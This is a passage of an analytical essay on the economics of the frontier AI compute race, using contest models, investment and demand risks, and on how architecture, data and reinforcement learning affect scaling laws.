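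Economists study such situations with contest models. The standard one descends from the work of Gordon Tullock, and Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives its results. Each of n firms decides how much to spend on winning a prize worth V. A firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and no firm gets its money back. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y, its expected profit is

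V·x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², so the firm keeps spending until V·Y/(x + Y)² falls to 1. With identical firms, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/n²

Four firms competing for $4 trillion would therefore spend $0.75 trillion each, or $3 trillion in all. Each has a one-in-four chance at the prize, worth $1 trillion on average, so each expects a profit of $0.25 trillion. The winner gains $3.25 trillion and each loser loses $0.75 trillion.

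If all four halved their budgets, each firm's chance of winning would stay the same and its expected profit would rise to $0.625 trillion. But any one of them could then raise its chance of winning to 47% and its expected profit to $0.88 trillion by spending about $1 trillion. So a lab might want everyone to slow down and still refuse to cut its own spending first.

Among other simplifications, the model assumes that firms are indifferent to risk, but a lab that has to borrow most of $0.75 trillion can't be. It also assumes that doubling a firm's spending doubles its weight in the contest. If its weight grew only with the square root of spending, each firm would spend half as much. Such diminishing returns are plausible for AI, since each further cut in loss takes a larger multiple of compute.

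Real contests also last for many rounds, and a firm that falls far behind has less reason to continue. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that players' expected total spending is always less than the prize if some finite number of rounds could decide the winner. The prize isn't fixed either, so more than one lab can profit. *Search Contests* (2026) gives AI labs as an example of competitors whose earnings depend on how good their own results are. Meta or Anthropic, for example, could come third and still have a good business.

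Overconfidence pushes the other way. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, let each firm overrate the effect of its own spending by a factor λ. Spending rises with λ as long as λ is below n − 1, which is 3 for four firms. In the simple version above, the formula becomes

x = λ(n − 1)V/(λ + n − 1)²

If each of the four firms thinks its money is twice as effective as it is, each believes it has a 40% chance of winning and spends $0.96 trillion, for a total of $3.84 trillion on a $4 trillion prize. Four firms together spend at most the full value of the prize, but five spend more than that once each overrates the effectiveness of its money by a little more than half. Overconfidence also draws more firms into the contest. These effects occur even when every firm judges the size of the prize correctly.

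*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three frontier labs that compete in a contest and share the risk of a catastrophe. The labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts, compared with 69 months if a common rule set their pace. Gan attributes most of the faster pace to the contest. However, Gan assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, then set the strength of the contest to make them do so. Impatience and disregard for shared risk account for less than a tenth of the incentive needed, so the contest accounts for the rest by construction. The result is best read as an estimate of how strong rivalry would have to be for labs to put half their compute into research. It also concerns only how labs divide their compute, since the total in the model doubles every six months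 whatever they do.

### Ordering before demand is clear

Amodei estimates that a data center takes a year or two to build or reserve, so a lab has to commit before it knows how much compute its customers will want. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, made the same case in October 2026: "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI to win*). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting (quoted in Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*). *The $700 billion AI bill* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks the main danger is moving too slowly rather than wasting a few hundred billion dollars.

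Capacity bought in advance works like an option, because it lets its owner serve demand that may not appear. In Amodei's steady state, $50 billion of serving compute supports $150 billion of revenue. At that ratio, a dollar of capacity earns three dollars if customers need it and nothing if they don't, so it is worth buying when there is more than a one-in-three chance they will. If the revenue from each dollar of serving capacity must also cover a dollar of research, the chance has to be above two in three.

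This reasoning depends heavily on margins. GPT-5 brought in $6 billion on $4 billion of compute. At that ratio, capacity used only to serve customers must have at least a two-in-three chance of finding them to break even. If its revenue must also cover an equal amount of research, it loses money even when demand is certain. Pichai's claim about the greater risk therefore holds only if margins are better than OpenAI's were in 2025 or the investment has a benefit that doesn't appear in sales.

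Amodei agrees with the logic but thinks a lab can spend too far ahead of its revenue. His company's revenue had grown tenfold a year, to an annualized $10 billion or so at the start of 2026. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so he could in theory order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But revenue would be only $250 billion if it grew fivefold a year instead, and $100 billion, a tenth of the compute bill, if the tenfold growth came a year late. He said no hedge on earth could save him from bankruptcy even if revenue reached $800 billion.

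Patel replied that somebody who expects "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one to three years ought to buy far more compute. Amodei answered that extra research compute brings diminishing returns and that being wrong by a year would be fatal. He also thought the industry was already on course to spend several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. His answer is persuasive for one company with limited reserves, and it shows that even a strong believer in general AI will hold back if the date is uncertain. Hyperscalers have more room for error. *Big Tech Is Spending More Than Ever on AI* (2025) reports that Zuckerberg told investors Meta would simply pivot if it turned out to be wrong about what it costs to reach artificial general intelligence.

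Waiting has an option value too, because a company that delays an order learns more about demand and gets a better chip for its money. Executives think this matters less than the customers they expect to lose to a rival in the meantime, so their case for ordering early relies partly on competition.

### Protecting older businesses

Hyperscalers also have existing businesses to protect. Pichai warned in 2024 that much worse outcomes could follow if Google failed to stay in front, and Asia Business Daily's *Overinvestment Is Better* interpreted this as fear of losing an entire market. Suppose a company makes $100 billion a year from search advertising and sees a 20% chance that a rival's AI will take half of it. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the company should be willing to pay up to that much annually to remove the threat, even if its own AI earns nothing. The search revenue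 it protects would not count as AI revenue, so comparing AI revenue with AI spending understates the incentive to invest. Rivals' defensive spending can also cancel out, leaving them all as exposed as before and with higher costs.

The spending is also less risky for hyperscalers because they can use the chips for something else. Amazon rents computing power to other companies, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October 2025, "As fast as we're adding capacity right now, we're monetizing it." Invezz's *Looking ahead to 2026* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that a significantly larger investment was "very likely to be profitable". One company could probably move its spare chips to advertising or ordinary cloud work, but it would be much harder for all of them to do so at once. The four biggest spenders expected their capital expenditure, mostly on data centers and their equipment, to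 be more than four times as high in 2026 as in 2023. If frontier AI disappointed, they would all be looking for other uses for their chips in the same year, and rental prices would fall.

### Why the money might stop

The simplest objection is that labs will need more money than investors have. Heninger (2025), in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, extrapolated the growth in capital raised by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. If that growth continued, the three would have raised about $780 billion by July 2027, over 60% of all the venture capital under management in the United States, and by July 2033 they would need more than the world's present wealth. Heninger doesn't predict what happens when the money runs short, but the extrapolation shows that growth must slow within a few years unless AI itself creates much of the wealth that funds it. Labs have already turned to debt and sovereign wealth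 funds, which can delay the slowdown but can't support a yearly tripling of capital for long.

Financiers can refuse to fund the spending well before that. In The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*, Kevin McNeil of the credit rating agency Moody's expects heavy capital spending to push some big technology companies into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more than their operations bring in. Analysts at the bank UBS say in the same article that investors want more discipline even though demand for AI is solid. Share prices can be fragile for the same reason. PitchBook (2026) calculates that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030 and gross margins of 40% to 50%. The margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. If it fell below 35%, the company's fair value would drop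 by 70% to 81%.

Customers can also refuse to spend. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) describes a survey in which the consultancy Bain asked nearly 1,000 companies about AI, and 40% reported cost savings of less than 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about the cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

Competition may take away the profits even if customers stay. David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia expects labs to compete prices down to the cost of serving one more request, as airlines do. Dubach adds in *AI Models Are the New Rebar* that customers can switch models by changing two lines of code, and that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from $30 to $0.10 per million tokens in three years. The price drop alone doesn't show that margins are shrinking, because the cost of serving also fell. The airline comparison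 also weakens the case for investing in labs more than it weakens compute forecasts, because airlines have kept buying planes while earning less than their cost of capital.

Amodei expects three or four firms with moderate profits, as in cloud computing, because entering the market is expensive and models have different strengths. He cites the Cournot model, in which a few firms each choose how much to produce and prices stay above cost. In the Bertrand model, firms selling identical products choose prices instead, and competition between just two eliminates profit. Cournot fits better while computing power is scarce, because a lab can't win customers it lacks the chips to serve. If the race leads labs to build too much, they will have idle chips and a strong incentive to cut prices. Amodei's expectation of moderate profits therefore depends on labs showing some restraint in how much they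 build, which the race discourages.

Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, make the threat more concrete. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* compares DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about $3.48 per million output tokens, with leading labs' flagship models at $12 to $25. Its author treats the gap as proof of the labs' high margins, but a critic could treat it as proof that the labs are about to lose their customers. The commenter under the essay doubts that the gap shows high margins, estimating that the largest frontier models cost 20 to 100 times as much to run per output token as an open model of DeepSeek's size.

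Chris Wood of the investment bank Jefferies thinks that, because of cheap Chinese open models, the most likely result of the boom is massive destruction of American capital. When Shontell (2026) put this to Porat in *Alphabet's chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, Porat pointed to the shortage of capacity. The shortage is real. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) says that in November 2026 companies that rent out chips reported customers lined up for years, even as analysts were trimming their forecasts of AI spending. But a queue shows only that buyers want more at today's price, and some of those buyers are labs spending investors' money.

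Chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly. Burch (2025), in *Economics of the AI Build-Out*, notes that many AI chips last less than three years. Assuming a five-year life, Dubach estimates yearly depreciation on the $690 billion of hyperscaler capex in 2026 at $115 billion to $140 billion. If all $690 billion went on equipment that lasted three years, yearly depreciation would be $230 billion. The true figure is lower than that because buildings and power lines last much longer. But a short chip life still weakens the case for ordering early, because if demand arrives two years late, a three-year chip has only one year left to earn back its cost, compared with three years for a five-year chip.

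Finally, suppliers fund some of the demand themselves. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, though nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. It has in effect exchanged $4 billion of chips for a stake in the lab. If the lab fails, the chipmaker loses both its stake and a major customer. Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI has some of these features. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Microsoft provided money and compute in return for a stake, rights to the technology and a share of revenue. Ed Zitron, a critic of the industry, points out in *Why Everybody Is Losing Money On AI* (Where's Your Ed At) that OpenAI pays a discounted rate for compute, which makes its margins look better than they would at market prices.

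Supplier funding is an old and legal practice, and a supplier may judge a customer's prospects better than a bank would. But it can mislead forecasters by making several companies' spending look like independent evidence of demand when all of it depends on the same few labs finding customers.

### The probability behind both conclusions

As Sevilla and colleagues say, the two sides can accept nearly all of each other's facts and still disagree, because they differ on how likely general AI is to arrive soon. If AI takes over most paid work, revenue could far exceed the cost of development, even with thin margins and short-lived models. An investor who doubts this will give more weight to today's margins.

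The contest model makes the dependence explicit. Suppose the prize is $16 trillion if general AI arrives before the money runs out and $1 trillion if it doesn't. These figures are invented, chosen so that a 20% chance of general AI gives an expected prize of $4 trillion, the prize used earlier.

| Chance of general AI in time | Expected prize | Spending by each of four firms | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
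| 0% | $1.00 trillion | $0.19 trillion | $0.75 trillion |
| 5% | $1.75 trillion | $0.33 trillion | $1.31 trillion |
| 20% | $4.00 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $3.00 trillion |
| 50% | $8.50 trillion | $1.59 trillion | $6.38 trillion |

If the chance of success is 20%, the firms spend $3 trillion and expect to profit on average, even though four times out of five they lose $2 trillion because the market is worth only $1 trillion. Wood could therefore be right about the most likely outcome and Pichai still right to invest. The labs' disagreement with their financiers over the odds is the one that matters. Total spending of $3 trillion breaks even if the chance of success is about 13%, so a financier who puts it at 5% should refuse to fund a plan that looks sensible to a lab that puts it at 20%.

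A high chance of building general AI justifies the labs' spending only if they also capture enough of the value it creates, and Amodei concedes that they might not. He says that if AI models become able to build other AI models, the ability could spread through the economy until no company has a lasting advantage. In that case, general AI would reduce the profits that labs expected when they invested in it.

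The odds can also fall. If LLM progress stalled and everyone lowered their estimate from 20% to 5%, spending in this example would drop by more than half, before any lab had run out of chips or electricity.

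## Does the scaling exponent depend on the architecture?

A new architecture can shift the scaling curve, saving the same fraction of compute at every scale, or make it steeper, so that the saving grows as training runs get bigger. A forecast that extended the old curve would be off by a fixed factor after a shift, but by a growing factor after a change of slope. The move from LSTMs to transformers probably changed the slope. Most improvements since then look like shifts, with a few possible exceptions.

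### Shift and slope

Suppose architectures A and B reach the same reducible loss at 10^20 FLOP, but A has a scaling exponent of 0.05 and B has one of 0.06. Training B with compute C then gives the same loss as training A with C multiplied by

g(C) = (C/10^20)^(0.06/0.05 − 1) = (C/10^20)^0.2

At 10^26 FLOP, C is a million times the starting point, and a million to the power 0.2 is about 16. A lab using A would therefore need about 16 times as much compute, or 1.6×10^27 FLOP, to match B at 10^26 FLOP.

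| Compute spent on the new method | Gain over A from B | Gain over A from a threefold shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10^17 FLOP | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1 | 3 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 | 3 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 16 | 3 |

B is worse than A below 10^20 FLOP, so a researcher who compared them at 10^17 FLOP would reject B, even though it does better at frontier scale. A researcher choosing between B and the threefold shift would prefer the shift at any budget up to about 2.4×10^22 FLOP.

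### From LSTMs to transformers

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, later revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained both to see whether switching from LSTMs to transformers changed the scaling exponent. They wanted to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods had made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

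The first experiments were ablations, in which a researcher replaces one part of a model with an older version and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same loss. On a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, most parts made little difference. A newer activation function (the nonlinear step inside each layer) reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44, and the AdamW optimizer by 1.67 compared with stochastic gradient descent. Rescaling the network's internal signals before each layer instead of after it reduced compute by a factor of 1.87. Learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%. The savings also overlapped, so undoing four changes together raised the compute needed by a factor of 1.33, whereas multiplying their separate effects predicts 3.55. Going back to an LSTM raised it by a factor of 7.9, compared with a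 predicted 21.7.

The gains from inventions of that size multiply to far less than 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues looked for changes whose value grows with scale. They trained one-layer LSTMs, "retro" transformers with four older components, and modern transformers on web text. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and they used separate learning rates for each family. After subtracting an irreducible loss of 1.9, they found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Ten times the compute therefore cuts reducible loss by about 14% in the LSTM and 19% in the modern transformer.

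The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending the curves gives a gain of about 77-fold at 2017 budgets. Just replacing the LSTM with an early transformer gives a 352-fold gain at a 2023 budget of 1.3×10^22 FLOP.

The other large gain came from replacing Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size with Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain rather than measuring it. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was correct and worked out the loss a model would reach under the older advice. The penalty is negligible around 10^19 FLOP, where the two recipes nearly agree, but it is a factor of 3.7 at 1.3×10^22, and their formula gives about 46 at 10^25. The penalty therefore grew with compute budgets, and labs could correct the mistake only once. It is unclear how many developers had followed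 the older advice.

Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, which brings the total to about 3,360. The estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times larger. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens and many small inventions might account for the difference. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of their total to the two changes that depend on scale. This is a share of the logarithm of the gain, which is the natural way to divide up factors that multiply. The other changes still matter, since without them training would take 2.6 times as much compute.

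The totals are much less certain than the measurements behind them. The largest transformer took roughly 2×10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure extrapolates the curves by a factor of more than 50,000 in compute. When Gundlach and colleagues held the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP and varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% either way, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they varied the gap without holding any measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust than the total, because it held in every case.

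The LSTM curve is the weakest part of the evidence, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly anyone did this for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, their models saw only 128 tokens at a time, which gave the transformers little chance to use long contexts, the source of much of their advantage according to Kaplan and colleagues. Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper slope for transformers than for LSTMs in speech models in 2021.

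If the measured gap is about right, a forecast made from LSTM curves in 2016 would have put the performance of 2023 about four years too late. A factor of 352 is about four years of growth at 4.1 times a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for the compute behind notable models. Alexander's expectation that progress resumes at the old rate after a change of technology would have been too cautious in this case. The next technology may have a shallower slope, but labs could then go back to transformers at the scale where the curves cross.

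### Why measured progress depends on the starting point

When a method's gain grows with compute, a lab that keeps the same method and buys more chips seems to be inventing better methods. In the example of A and B, if budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, B's gain over A rises by a third every year, even though nobody has improved B.

Gundlach and colleagues make the same comparison with their own curves. They consider a series of modern transformers trained on ever larger compute budgets, with one extra improvement that raises efficiency by a constant factor of 2. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary modern transformers. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers shows what today's labs are gaining from new ideas.

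Labs already use transformers, so their present curve includes the steeper slope. A forecaster who calculates effective compute by multiplying the expected growth in physical compute by a rate of algorithmic progress measured from an older method therefore counts part of the growth twice. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 corresponds to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. It treats progress as a function of time, not compute, so a forecast that uses it could include some of this double counting.

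Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that a handful of scale-dependent changes might produce much of the measured efficiency gain, that better data might produce most of it, and that earlier studies mostly accounted for neither. Relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If much of the measured progress came from growing budgets, that progress would also slow when budgets stopped growing.

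### Evidence that the slope stays the same

The traditional view is that better methods shift the scaling curve without changing its exponent. Joel Hestness and others reached that conclusion in 2017 from experiments in several fields, including translation, speech and images. Their study appeared only months after the transformer, so it could provide little evidence about the effect of that architecture.

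*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) surveys the exponents that later papers reported. Nearly all the papers that fit loss without an irreducible term get an exponent of about 0.05, as Kaplan and colleagues did. The exponent is 0.048 for both GPT-3 and a 2024 study by the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and between 0.048 and 0.056 for most of the rest.

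The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A fit that leaves out the irreducible loss E gives an exponent of roughly κ × (L − E)/L, because only the reducible part of the loss falls. With Chinchilla's κ of 0.154, an E of 1.69 and a total loss L of 2.5, the exponent is 0.05. Raising κ by 10% would change it by only 0.005, which is within the survey's spread. Nearly all the models in the survey are also transformers, so it is better evidence about datasets and training recipes than about architecture.

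In their own experiments, Ferbach and colleagues compared optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters using AdamW, the newer Muon, and several others, including one they designed that saves up to 40% of compute. The exponents for reducible loss were between 0.073 and 0.077. A better optimizer therefore seems to shift the scaling curve without changing its slope, though the researchers want larger experiments before ruling out a small change.

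They also got exponents from 0.048 to 0.074 out of the same AdamW runs by changing only the highest value that the fit allowed for the irreducible loss, E. That relative difference is bigger than the one between the exponents of Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM and transformer. Different papers use different text and make different assumptions about E, so comparing their exponents can't show that one architecture scales more steeply than another. The comparison has to come from a single study that treats both architectures alike.

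A few recent studies test this for alternatives to the standard transformer. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares transformers with linear recurrent networks, which carry a running summary forward as LSTMs do but are much more efficient to train, and with a hybrid that has three recurrent layers for every transformer layer. In models of 60 million to 760 million parameters, the exponents were statistically indistinguishable. The hybrid did better because it had a lower B, the constant in the data term B/D^β. If β is 0.28, as in Chinchilla, a 10% lower B lets a model reach the same data term with about 31% less text at any scale.

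*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) studied a modernized LSTM. xLSTMs and transformers of the same size performed about equally well when each had the best size for its computing budget. The xLSTM performed better for a given budget because it needs less computation to process a sequence, so the same budget can train a larger model. This result also suggests that the gap Gundlach and colleagues measured is specific to the LSTM design of 2012 and does not apply to recurrent networks in general.

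### Evidence that the slope can change

The best-established candidate is the mixture-of-experts model, which divides parts of its network into many "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can store far more parameters than it uses on any one token. Gundlach and colleagues treated its gain over a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token, as a constant factor of 2.

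Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain from using a mixture of experts grows as a power of compute. Their formula predicts a gain of more than 7 at 10^22 FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time. To check this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. This single comparison confirms the size of the gain at one scale but can't confirm that the gain keeps growing.

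Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites another study that estimates a gain of about 20 at only 10^20 FLOP. The two estimates differ in size, but the gain grows with compute in both. If the gain at 2023 budgets were 7 instead of 2, Gundlach and colleagues' total would rise from 3,360 to about 12,000, leaving less than a factor of two unexplained.

A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), derives the more traditional result that these models have the same exponents as dense models, provided that one counts only the parameters in use. It finds that adding experts mainly changes the constants. In practice, it may matter little whether the architecture changes the exponent or only the constants. Tian and colleagues also found that the gain rises as a model uses a smaller share of its experts, so a lab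 that made each generation sparser than the last would have a growing advantage even if no single design changed the exponent.

Looped transformers run some of their layers more than once on each token, to get more computation from the same parameters. In many earlier comparisons, the looped model used more compute than the non-looped one. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ByteDance, compared looped and non-looped models with closely matched compute per token, total parameters and memory needed to run the model. Its looped model is a mixture-of-experts transformer that runs the middle half of its layers twice. In models with up to 54 billion parameters, looping saved between 6.8% and 18.0% of training compute, and the saving grew with scale. By contrast, *SMELT* reports that Schwethelm and others found looped dense models performed worse than non-looped ones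 at equal compute, because running a block twice was worth only about 1.4 separate blocks.

Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, make the most direct case that architecture can change the scaling exponent. Their best method starts with a fairly shallow transformer and, between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, copies its middle blocks to make it deeper. A standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match this method at 10^18 FLOP and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and its loss was slightly lower than predicted. If the fitted curves hold up to 10^25 FLOP, a standard transformer would need 2.7 times as much compute at that scale.

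They suspect that a network learns simple patterns first and can't use all its depth early in training. Since larger models are deeper, a fixed design would waste a growing share of its compute. Some of their evidence supports an explanation based on depth. The gain from a simpler change, which rescales the signal between blocks and adds back the output of an early block, rose from 1.12 to 1.25 over the same range. That gain stopped growing when they made models wider but not deeper.

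Looping by itself did not improve the exponent in their dense models, contrary to *SMELT*'s result for mixtures of experts.

The effect is small compared with that of replacing the LSTM with the transformer. Between 10^20 and 10^25 FLOP, Chen and colleagues' projected gain grows by a factor of 1.7, while Gundlach and colleagues' exponents imply that the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 25. The slight difference between the latter's exponents for retro and modern transformers, which they treat as practically no difference, implies a factor of 1.6. Researchers therefore disagree about whether architecture changes the slope partly because they differ on how large a change is worth mentioning.

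Larger changes seem possible outside language. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that restricting which items a model compares with one another multiplied the training exponent by 1.39, about the same as the ratio between the transformer's exponent and the LSTM's. But the fit has no irreducible term, and predicting what users will click on is a very different problem from predicting text.

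### How much comes from the data

Many theorists think the scaling exponent depends mainly on the data. In a simple model that Eric Michaud and others proposed in 2023, text contains a huge number of separate patterns, and the k-th most common one appears with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A network learns the common patterns first. Once it has learned n of them, the rest add a loss proportional to n^−a. If every pattern takes the same amount of compute to learn, n is proportional to C, so the scaling exponent is a, which is a property of the text.

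An architecture that learns every pattern with half the compute then shifts the curve without changing its slope. An architecture changes the slope only if it saves a larger fraction of the compute on rare patterns than on common ones. The transformer may have done this, if rare patterns more often depend on words that are far apart, which LSTMs have trouble connecting.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives the theory some support by reproducing the basic scaling-law results in transformers with only two layers and short contexts, so the power law doesn't need a complex network. Data can also change the shape of the curve. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which discarding the right training examples made error fall faster than any power law, though they add that most web datasets differ only moderately.

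*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) addresses a separate claim, that data has driven recent gains. Patel and Han took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss on different texts isn't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and the newer recipes helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a better recipe didn't need a particular dataset to work.

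This result is largely compatible with Gundlach and colleagues'. Patel and Han's oldest recipe is GPT-2, a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the transformer, which had the largest effect in the other study. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not detect a gain from better data. Both studies found that changes to the transformer itself have brought modest savings at small scale.

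Patel and Han measured how much compute better data saves, which doesn't show whether better data changes the slope. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that it doesn't. When they switched from ordinary web text to a version filtered for educational value, scores on other tests improved by a constant factor, and the slope advantage of their growing models stayed about the same.

The gain from filtering may shrink at frontier scale. Patel and Han suggest that the choice of training text matters more for a small model, because a large one has room for nearly everything. They also suggest that a lab that filters strictly runs out of text and has to repeat it. Forethought cites a paper that found filtering helps at low compute, but with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. We therefore can't assume that a factor of 12 at 10^19 FLOP also holds at 10^26.

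A year earlier, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) had argued that data was important, but it also noted that large labs had begun to adopt bigger architectural changes and that the Muon optimizer was starting to replace AdamW.

### What small experiments can show about the frontier

Small experiments are good at detecting large differences in slope. In runs that took three days on eight aging GPUs, the LSTM's disadvantage nearly quadrupled between one loss level and the next. Subtle differences are much harder to detect. The rise from 1.30 to 1.55 that Chen and colleagues found over a hundredfold range of compute corresponds to a change in loss of less than 1%.

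Poor tuning can easily cause an error that large. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified transformers with the standard transformer's settings, the improvement in its exponent vanished, so older studies that found equal slopes may have missed real differences. Poor tuning can also create a false difference if one architecture's settings get worse as its models grow. This is the main worry about the LSTM curve.

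The curve may also bend outside the measured range. Ferbach and colleagues got a better fit by adding two power laws, a steep one with an exponent of about 0.21 that matters most in small models and a gradual one of about 0.03 that matters more in large models. If that fit is right, a slope measured on small models would overstate how quickly large ones improve. Some of the steepness comes from including the vocabulary parameters in the compute count. When they left those out, the steep exponent fell to about 0.13.

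Frontier training runs differ from small ones in more than size. Small runs rarely become unstable or exceed the memory of their chips, so they don't show the benefit of inventions that prevent those failures. Patel and Han think the main contribution of model research was making very large runs possible, more than saving compute. Scarce text can also change which architecture is best. Chen and colleagues found that with plenty of fresh text, the best number of passes through the looped layers was between one and two at every budget. When they trained ten times over on the same 100 million tokens, the best number rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest.

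Long extrapolation can still work within a single technology. Ferbach and colleagues note that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But those models shared GPT-4's recipe, and OpenAI had years of experience in scaling it. A successor to the transformer would start with neither advantage, so early forecasts of its slope would need much wider margins of error.

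## Did the regularities survive the move to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning?

Since late 2024, labs have changed how they use compute to make models more capable, which tests compute-based forecasts. Until then, most progress came from scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, improved mainly through reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers and longer reasoning before each reply. Capability kept rising afterwards, probably faster than before, but growth in pretraining compute no longer explained the rise.

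A shortage of chips helped cause the change. According to the newsletter Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the earlier pattern of hundredfold jumps. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that such a run takes at least 200,000 GPUs for months, and OpenAI had about 500,000 for all its work at the start of 2025. GPT-4.5, a large pretrained model released that February, had also disappointed. Reasoning offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the compute, so OpenAI released GPT-5 with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. This shows that labs found a way to improve with less compute when they barely had the chips to continue the earlier pattern, not that the pretraining law failed.

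### How the new methods use compute

In RL, a model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems for every update. Each correct attempt earned +1 and each wrong one −1, and the model learned from the difference between an attempt's reward and the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 succeed, the average is −0.5, so a success counts for +1.5 and a failure for −0.5. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The model therefore learns less from a fixed set of problems as it improves. Most of the computing goes into producing attempts, which took 64 of the 80 GPUs in a typical run.

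Longer reasoning uses compute after training. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token uses 2×10^14 FLOP for a 1,000-token reply and 6×10^15 FLOP if it writes 30 times as much. Its score can rise a lot even though its training compute hasn't changed.

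### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula to the share of attempts that succeed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before RL, C is the compute spent on RL, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

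When C is much larger than C_mid, the formula reduces to R ≈ A − D/C^B, where D is a constant. This has the same form as the pretraining law, with the shortfall from the ceiling in place of the reducible loss, but the exponent is much larger. Khatri and colleagues found a B of about 2 for their final recipe, ScaleRL, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the possible gain takes only nine times the compute, whereas halving the reducible loss in pretraining takes 50 to 90 times. An RL run on a fixed model and a fixed set of problems therefore achieves most of its possible gain within one or two orders of magnitude of compute.

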